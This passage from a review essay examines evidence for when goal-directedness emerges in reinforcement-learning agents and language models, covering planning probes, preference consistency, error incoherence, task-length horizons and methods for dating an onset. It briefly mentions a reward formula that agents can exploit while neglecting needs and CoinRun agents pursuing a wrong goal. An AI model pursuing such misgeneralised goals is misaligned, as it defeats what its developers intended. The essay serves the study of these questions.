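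The later decline probably doesn't mean that the network planned less. The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. While it circles, the accuracy of its plan improves by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other levels. Forcing it to wait for six steps removes about three quarters of the early circles, so most of them seem to give the network more time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network got better at judging when to think on medium levels, which would make extra time from the experimenters less useful.

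In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the agent's plan and its benefit from waiting emerge together during training. They trained a separate network of the same design for 250 million steps and examined a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They also measured how many more of 1,000 levels the agent solved when it was made to stand still for five steps.

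The probes' accuracy, the benefit of waiting, and the improvement in the decoded plan while the agent stood still all rose over the same early stretch of training. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses the plan, and we would expect this pattern if it did. But many things improve early in training, so these measures could rise together without depending on each other. The probes also predict the agent's own future moves, which are harder to predict while the agent still wanders. Low probe accuracy at an early checkpoint may therefore reflect erratic behaviour as well as a missing plan.

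Their interventions on the fully trained network are more convincing. When they added the probes' learned patterns to the last layer's activations, the agent took the longer of two routes in 98.8 percent of trials, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns. They also built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of these without waiting and the vast majority when it waited, and editing its plan could have a similar effect. These edits would be worth repeating at the early checkpoints because they could show when the plan begins to control the agent.

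Some of their other examples resemble the biologists' plasticity. When a wall appeared across a planned route partway through a level, the agent found another way round. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it sometimes changed its plan and sometimes didn't. The network also planned routes for boxes on boards with no agent to push them, which suggests that boxes and targets trigger planning even when the plan can't be carried out. All of these examples come from the finished network, so they don't show when in training the ability appeared.

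### Foragers that can see their own hunger

During training, the foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues became less random and apparently moved away from what a greedy rule would choose. The finished agents' choices suggest something more flexible than a fixed routine, which those two trends alone would not rule out. An agent sees only a 9 × 11 window. In a new arena it first explores in widening loops, then returns to food patches it has already found, often by direct routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict, 50 steps before an agent ate, which patch it would choose. The agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those with more predators, while nearness to water made no difference. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made performance much worse. Fitting the same model at each checkpoint would show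 when a patch's history starts to influence the choice.

The reward depends on four internal quantities: health, food, water and energy. On a scale where 5 is half full, it is

reward = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(water − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent with all four above half earns 0.5 per step. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only in that case, but their formula still gives 0.3 with one quantity below half and 0.1 with two. An agent can therefore neglect some of its needs and still collect reward.

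This set-up is closer to an organism than most, because the agent observes its own hunger and dies if its health runs out. Testers could adapt the experiment that compares starved and well-fed bacteria in the same gradient. At each checkpoint, they could freeze the weights, place the agent between a cow and a lake, and set either its food or its water to full. An agent that goes to the cow in both cases is following the sight of food, whether or not it needs to eat. If the agent's choice changed with its needs, that would be weaker evidence of goal-directedness than a rat's response to spoiled food, because the agent has already experienced both hunger and fullness in training.

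### A landscape in a language model's choices

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, looked for a goal-like pattern in how language models move between the stages of a task. In one task, the model picks which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it picks the next of twelve checks on a physics solution. They started the model at each stage 4,096 times and recorded T_ij, the share of times it went from stage i to stage j.

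They then gave every stage a height φ, which they call its potential, by minimising

(1/n) Σ T_ij · e^(−(φ_i − φ_j)/2)

where the sum runs over all allowed moves and n is the number of stages. This puts the stages that the model tends to leave above those it tends to enter, without using any information about reward. The *order parameter* r is the correlation, across pairs of stages, between the difference in height φ_i − φ_j and the log ratio of forward to backward moves, ln(T_ij / T_ji).

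Suppose a model goes from A to B twice as often as from B to A, from B to C twice as often as back, and from A to C four times as often as back. The log ratios are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39. Heights of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C match them exactly, so r is 1. If the model instead goes from A to B, from B to C and from C to A more often than back, no heights can fit, because A would have to be higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

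Song and Zhu can explain why training should raise r. Their training rewards the model's choices but penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If Q_ij is the starting model's share of moves, u_j the reward for arriving at stage j, and β the strength of the penalty relative to the reward, the ideal result is

T_ij = Q_ij · e^(u_j/β) / Z_i

where Z_i makes the shares from stage i add up to 1. Dividing by the same expression for the reverse move and taking logarithms gives

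ln(T_ij / T_ji) = (u_j − u_i)/β + (ln Z_j − ln Z_i) + ln(Q_ij / Q_ji)

Each of the first two terms is the difference between a number for one stage and a number for the other, so heights assigned to the stages can fit these terms perfectly. Only the last term, inherited from the starting model, can have a nonzero sum around a loop of stages. Further rounds of training act like a smaller β, so the first two terms come to dominate and r rises toward 1.

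In both tasks, r rose over eight rounds of post-training in the language model Qwen3.5-9B. On the safety-test task, r also rose from 0.10 to 0.51 in Gemma-4-E4B, a model from another family, while its average reward rose from 0.61 to 0.79, though the uncertainty on its r values is wide. The change carried over to reworded instructions and related scenarios, but models trained on the safety tests showed almost no change on the physics task.

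Reward can rise without a rise in r. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick its most likely options more often, raised the reward but not r. This makes sense because a lower temperature exaggerates all of a model's preferences, including the circular ones. In another comparison, Song and Zhu added rewards that depended on the move itself, not only on where it ended. Training still raised the reward, but the final r fell from 0.78 to 0.46 as these extra rewards grew.

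The order parameter r resembles persistence because a model with a high r drifts toward the same stages wherever it starts. It also resembles McShea's guiding field, except that the heights summarise the model's own choices, whereas McShea's field lies outside the system it guides. But r measures only how consistent a model's bias is. Halving every log ratio leaves the correlation unchanged, so a very faint bias can score as high as a strong one. The measure is also too broad, since a ball in a bowl on a shaking table would score close to 1.

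Zero is probably the wrong null baseline too. Eight stages form 28 pairs, and seven adjustable height differences can partly fit 28 arbitrary log ratios by chance. Song and Zhu could estimate the baseline by shuffling the destinations of each stage's choices and recalculating r. Until someone does, the rise in Gemma's score is more informative than its final value. Even a valid score of 1 would show only that the model ranks its options consistently, as agents trained to reach coloured shapes did. The model never carries out a sequence of moves in these measurements, so they don't test whether it would recover from an interruption.

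### Agents before post-training

Some of a language model's ability to act as an agent appears before post-training. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, to test nine checkpoints from the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model. A model at this stage only continues text, so they wrote each task as a log of thoughts, commands and results for it to extend. The log began with a few steps from another model that had already been post-trained. The model being tested could get one hint for trying to finish without editing anything and one for repeating an action.

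| Checkpoint | Context in training (tokens) | Agent-like logs in training data | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | 8,000 | No | 10.15% |
| Two thirds through stage 3 | 32,000 | Yes | 22.95% |
| End of stage 3 | 32,000 | Yes | 27.30% |
| End of stage 4 | 128,000 | Yes | 29.95% |
| End of stage 5 | 256,000 | Yes | 30.65% |

The largest rise came in stage 3, when the developers introduced logs resembling those of agents at work and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these changes coincide, so it's unclear from the result which one mattered. Training one copy with only the logs and another with only the longer texts would separate their effects. The rise also looks fairly steady within the stage, with about 75 percent of it occurring in the first 67 percent of the stage's training text.

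Fixing more bugs is mainly evidence of ability. The opening steps also already show an agent working purposefully on the bug, so the model may be continuing that pattern without any tendency to start one. Qin and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same opening for a given bug, which makes the comparison fair, but each checkpoint could still be continuing the pattern. An opening in which the agent looks through files aimlessly would help to show whether later checkpoints start working on the bug on their own.

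The hints could be a more direct measure of goal-directedness than the score. A checkpoint that repeats a failed command has stopped making progress, and it receives a hint to try something else. Researchers could record how often each checkpoint needs the hint and whether it then switches to a method that works. This would be comparable to what Jennings investigated with *Stentor* and the carmine powder.

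### A system that predicts its own effects

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, worked with a much smaller recurrent network, of 192 units, that learns to predict four fluctuating signals. At first it can only watch. Later it can also act, and each action shifts one of the signals. Ye measures *agency gain* as

agency gain = (prediction error without knowing the action) − (prediction error knowing it)

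If the errors are 0.9 and 0.2 (invented values), agency gain is 0.7. A positive value means the action affects what the system observes and the system can use this information. As a check, Ye hides the action from the better-informed predictor, while letting it affect the signal as usual, and looks for a jump in error.

Agency gain is closest to the feedback criterion, since a system that steers has to affect what it senses. But a system can have a large agency gain without steering toward anything, for example by changing a signal at random, and in some of Ye's training phases the actions are random. The network showed a kind of persistence even before it could act, since its internal state recovered by 95 percent after a burst of noise.

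One of Ye's experiments compares this network with a control whose actions have the same statistical properties but don't depend on its internal state. Both networks learned to represent whether they were currently acting, the first with 95.3 percent accuracy and the control with 91.9 percent. After Ye removed the training signal for this representation, the first network's accuracy was still 94.9 percent, while the control's fell to 53.9 percent, close to chance. Ye concludes that a system keeps a representation of its own activity only if that representation is useful for prediction.

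That conclusion doesn't follow, because Ye had frozen all the weights by then, so neither network could unlearn anything. The difference must come from how their internal activity developed over the next 5,000 steps. The difference is still interesting, but it isn't evidence that training preserves useful representations and discards useless ones. Ye also built his "developmental sequence" by adding components one at a time across experiments, so the order in which abilities appear partly reflects the order in which he added the components.

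### Do mechanism, behaviour and reward change together?

Only the Sokoban network has dates for both its mechanism and its behaviour from the same training run. Some weights acquired the right signs at 19 million steps, and most of the benefit of waiting had appeared by 70 million. Because the first date is near the start of a change and the second is near the end of one, the mechanism and the behaviour could have begun to emerge much less than 51 million steps apart. Bush and colleagues' results, in which plans and the benefit of waiting rise together, are consistent with this.

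Reward is a poor guide to how consistently a model chooses or how an agent behaves. In Song and Zhu's experiments, reward rose whether or not the model's choices became more consistent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that agents with a full view and agents that could see only ahead behaved very differently despite similar final performance. Ordinary test scores can also miss changes during training. Qin and colleagues report that their bug-fixing test distinguished checkpoints that scored almost the same on conventional pretraining benchmarks. Whether any of these changes counts as sudden depends partly on how researchers score them.

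None of these studies moved the goal at every checkpoint and checked whether the agent followed it. The Sokoban network would be a good first test because its checkpoints already exist. Testers could move a target partway through a level, count how many of the agent's next pushes bring a box closer to the new position, and compare that count with random pushes on the same board. If they also cut the winner-takes-all connections at each checkpoint, they could see whether the agent begins to follow moved targets before, after or at the same time as those connections begin to matter.

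## Separating a real onset from an artefact, and the effect of scale

A steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a score. Suppose an agent must get 50 steps right to finish a task, with the same independent chance of success at each step. Its chance of finishing is its chance of success at one step raised to the power of 50.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Tasks finished |
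|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% |

A graph of finished tasks makes this agent seem to learn almost nothing for a long time and then become competent, but a graph of wrong steps shows it improving at a constant rate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the apparent suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets each token (fragment of text) right with probability p, and tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. Schaeffer and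 colleagues acknowledged that tokens aren't really independent, so this is only approximate, but OpenAI's GPT-3 models followed the pattern. On four-digit addition, performance jumped with model size when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. They found that over 92 percent of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

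They also found that even the smallest models scored above chance when tested on more questions. In the 50-step example, an agent with 90 percent accuracy per step has a 60 percent chance of finishing none of 100 tasks, so it could easily look untrained. If it carries on after mistakes, the same 100 attempts contain 5,000 steps, enough to estimate its accuracy per step to within about one percentage point. A harsh score can therefore make the onset look late as well as sudden.

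Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that smooth scores can mislead too. Schaeffer's team had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose a test's questions have four options, each correct equally often. A model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25 percent averages 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues concluded that abilities appear when a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that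 the choice of metric doesn't explain the jumps on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic.

Some changes inside networks are also abrupt on continuous measures. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. These form within a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text and the loss curve has a visible bump. The loss is a continuous measure averaged over many tokens, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the abrupt change.

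*Grokking* is harder to classify as a real onset or an artefact. A small network memorises its training examples and then, much later, rather suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. Its loss on new examples fell abruptly, but the mechanism that produced the right answers had been developing gradually before then, while memorised answers masked its effect.

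*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer's argument explains many of the jumps researchers have claimed, but it doesn't justify dismissing sudden changes in general. For goal-directedness, testers should plot at least one all-or-nothing score and one graded score from the same runs, and call a change sudden only if it's abrupt on both.

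### Confounds

A real change in measured goal-directedness can reflect a change in something else, most obviously ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), an interim report, had models run a simulated business and choose the most profitable decisions within a budget. Its null baseline was about 0.5 rather than 0, because only an agent trying to lose money would score 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat random choice, and GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-3.5 Turbo overspent or misused its tools more than five times per run, while GPT-4o did so less than once, so GPT-4o may have scored higher only because it was better at budgeting and using its tools. GPT-4o did poorly when the most profitable option was illegal or against company values, probably because it had a competing aim.

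The interim report deliberately counts competence as part of goal-directedness, since an incompetent agent is less dangerous. This makes sense for assessing danger but not for determining when goal-directedness first appears. Scores that account for what a system is able to do, such as Everitt's, help with this problem.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how they respond to further training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. Two checkpoints that both fail a test of goal pursuit could similarly differ in how much further training they would need to pass it.

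The prompt may also supply the goal. A reader of the interim report objected that it mainly tested how well models pursue a goal they have just been given. The bug-fixing test that Qin's team gave to unfinished models has a similar problem, since it opens with another agent already at work. Mao and colleagues found that even a short instruction can have a large effect. They trained a checkpoint on prompts in which random text replaced the maths questions, and gave out rewards at random. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

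Testers could run each checkpoint with the goal stated in the prompt, with a different goal stated, and with none. The first checkpoint that pursues whatever goal the prompt states marks when the model began to follow stated goals. Testers have evidence that training gave the model a goal of its own only if it keeps pursuing an outcome when the prompt states no goal or a different one.

A test that resembles the training data causes a related error, because a checkpoint may have learned the format rather than the task. Qin and colleagues tested models on the same bugs using two versions of the software that connects a model to its tools. Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.85 percent with the first version and 32.95 percent with the second, while Qwen3-30B fell from 7.38 to 4.00 percent. Differences of this size between two set-ups could easily be mistaken for an onset. Repeating the test in an unfamiliar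 format, with newly generated problems, would help rule out this error.

Finally, one training run may be unrepresentative. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint with random rewards in 16 runs. It started at 13.5 percent and gained 4.5 percentage points on average, but the best run reached 80 percent. Someone who saw only that run would probably have credited the reward with the improvement, although the reward contained no information about which answers were right. A random-reward run is therefore a good control for claims that a network learned its goal from a reward, much as unpaired stimuli are in conditioning experiments.

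### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The best-known claim about goals and model size comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as indifferent.

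They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

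The fit improved with model size. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, became rarer and fell below 1 percent of triples in the largest models. Random choice would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret these trends as the emergence of value systems.

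Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that a single ranking underlies such choices. If it did, a model that usually prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z at least as strongly as it prefers x to y or y to z. This is a stricter requirement than having no cycles. On nearly every task, the seven models they tested violated it more often than noise could explain. In a set of moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

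Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several internally consistent rankings. If a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. A mixture often predicted choices better than a single ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but judging jokes took about three.

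One of their control tasks, which asked the models which of two US cities has the larger population, raises a more basic doubt. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to that too, but this isn't evidence that the model wants cities to be large. Larger models answer many kinds of question more consistently, so consistency about outcomes may show only that a model has settled opinions about which outcomes people would call better.

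*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika's team measured what models say they prefer rather than what they choose when something depends on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the stated preferences affect behaviour. They first replicated the consistent rankings in seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the best entry would bring about a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking for half of the texts and from the bottom third for the other half. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the texts written for top-third outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

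The models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Attaching an obviously harmful outcome made the work worse than attaching none. So the method could detect a change in quality, but the models' own preferences didn't produce one. In the terms that Heyes and Dickinson used for rats, the value of these outcomes didn't control the behaviour. The models may still have been pursuing some other goal, such as doing what the user asked, which the promised outcome wouldn't affect.

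### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined consistency in models' failures instead. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

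Across science questions, bug fixing and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a procedure that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

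"More incoherent" is easy to misread, because error-incoherence is variance's share of the error and can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model should stop an agent at a marked square on a line, but stops it 2 squares too far on average, with a variance of 1. Its error, the squared bias plus the variance, is 4 + 1 = 5, and its error-incoherence is 20 percent. A larger model stops the agent 0.5 squares too far on average, with a variance of 0.75. Its error is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and its error-incoherence is 75 percent. The larger model has less bias and less variance, yet it is more "incoherent". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between this technical meaning and the everyday one. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied by revising the accompanying blog post to say that the measure concerns only variance's share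 of the error, not the total error or the consistency of successful attempts.

The finding that longer reasoning is more incoherent has a different weakness. Harder problems take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were again more incoherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make almost any of them plausible. The questions would then produce this pattern in any model.

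These results are even weaker evidence about wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed training had rewarded the right behaviour, so the models had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal. They acknowledge that bias could dominate where the training objective is badly specified. The CoinRun agents are an example, since they repeatedly failed in the same way, by running past the coin to the end of the level. The frontier models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also far behind current ones.

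These results are compatible with Mazeika's, because Mazeika's team averaged many one-letter answers to each question, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele's team wanted to measure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, variance fell in proportion to group size. A large model could therefore have a clear ranking on average and still behave erratically in a single long attempt.

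### Longer tasks

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and find that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR uses a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR reported in an earlier note (2026) that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months.

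An agent can complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes, without any stronger attachment to a goal. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 7 steps at 0.90 and 69 at 0.99, so making a tenth as many mistakes allows it to finish tasks roughly ten times as long. According to the earlier note, a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work independently, and horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision, partly because models process images poorly. Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

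Long tasks give testers more opportunities to observe persistence. Halfway through a task, testers could break something the agent depends on, such as a file, and record whether the agent repairs it and returns to the task.

### A procedure for dating an onset

Testers should choose the measure, the goal and the analysis before looking at any checkpoint. Otherwise they can try several measures and report whichever shows the clearest jump. They then need a null baseline from many untrained networks of the same design.

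Checkpoints have to be close together where the change might occur. If they are 10 million steps apart, a jump between two of them looks the same as a steady rise. A first training run with sparse checkpoints can locate the rise, and a second run can save checkpoints more often around it.

A *change-point test* estimates whether and when a series starts to follow a different pattern. Suppose the baseline is 0 and persistence is 0.00, 0.01, −0.01, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 million steps. Testers can compare three descriptions of these scores by adding up the squared differences between each description and the scores. The total is 0.080 for the best constant, 0.012 for the best straight line, and 0.0002 for a line that stays at 0 until 4 million steps and then rises. The last description fits best with only two adjustable numbers, the same as the straight line, so the estimated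 onset is 4 million steps.

Because the test checks every possible starting point, it will sometimes find a convincing change in noise. Testers can estimate how often this happens by running the same search on simulated scores that never rise. They should also run it on scores for persistence toward unrewarded squares, to rule out general learning about the board.

Testers should then repeat the whole procedure on networks trained from different random starting weights (different *seeds*), and identify when the onset occurs in each run before combining the results. If five networks change abruptly at 4, 4, 5, 6 and 11 million steps, their average score will climb gradually from 4 to 11 million, and a sudden onset will look smooth. Schaeffer's team described the opposite artefact, in which a gradual change looks sudden.

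Finding the model size at which goal pursuit begins is harder, because developers usually train only a few sizes, and these often also differ in their data or post-training. A partial solution, based on Du's approach, is to compare models with the same pretraining loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can predict text equally well. If goal pursuit appears at the same loss in both, size probably matters only because it helps a model learn to predict text. If it appears at a higher loss in the larger model, size has some additional effect.
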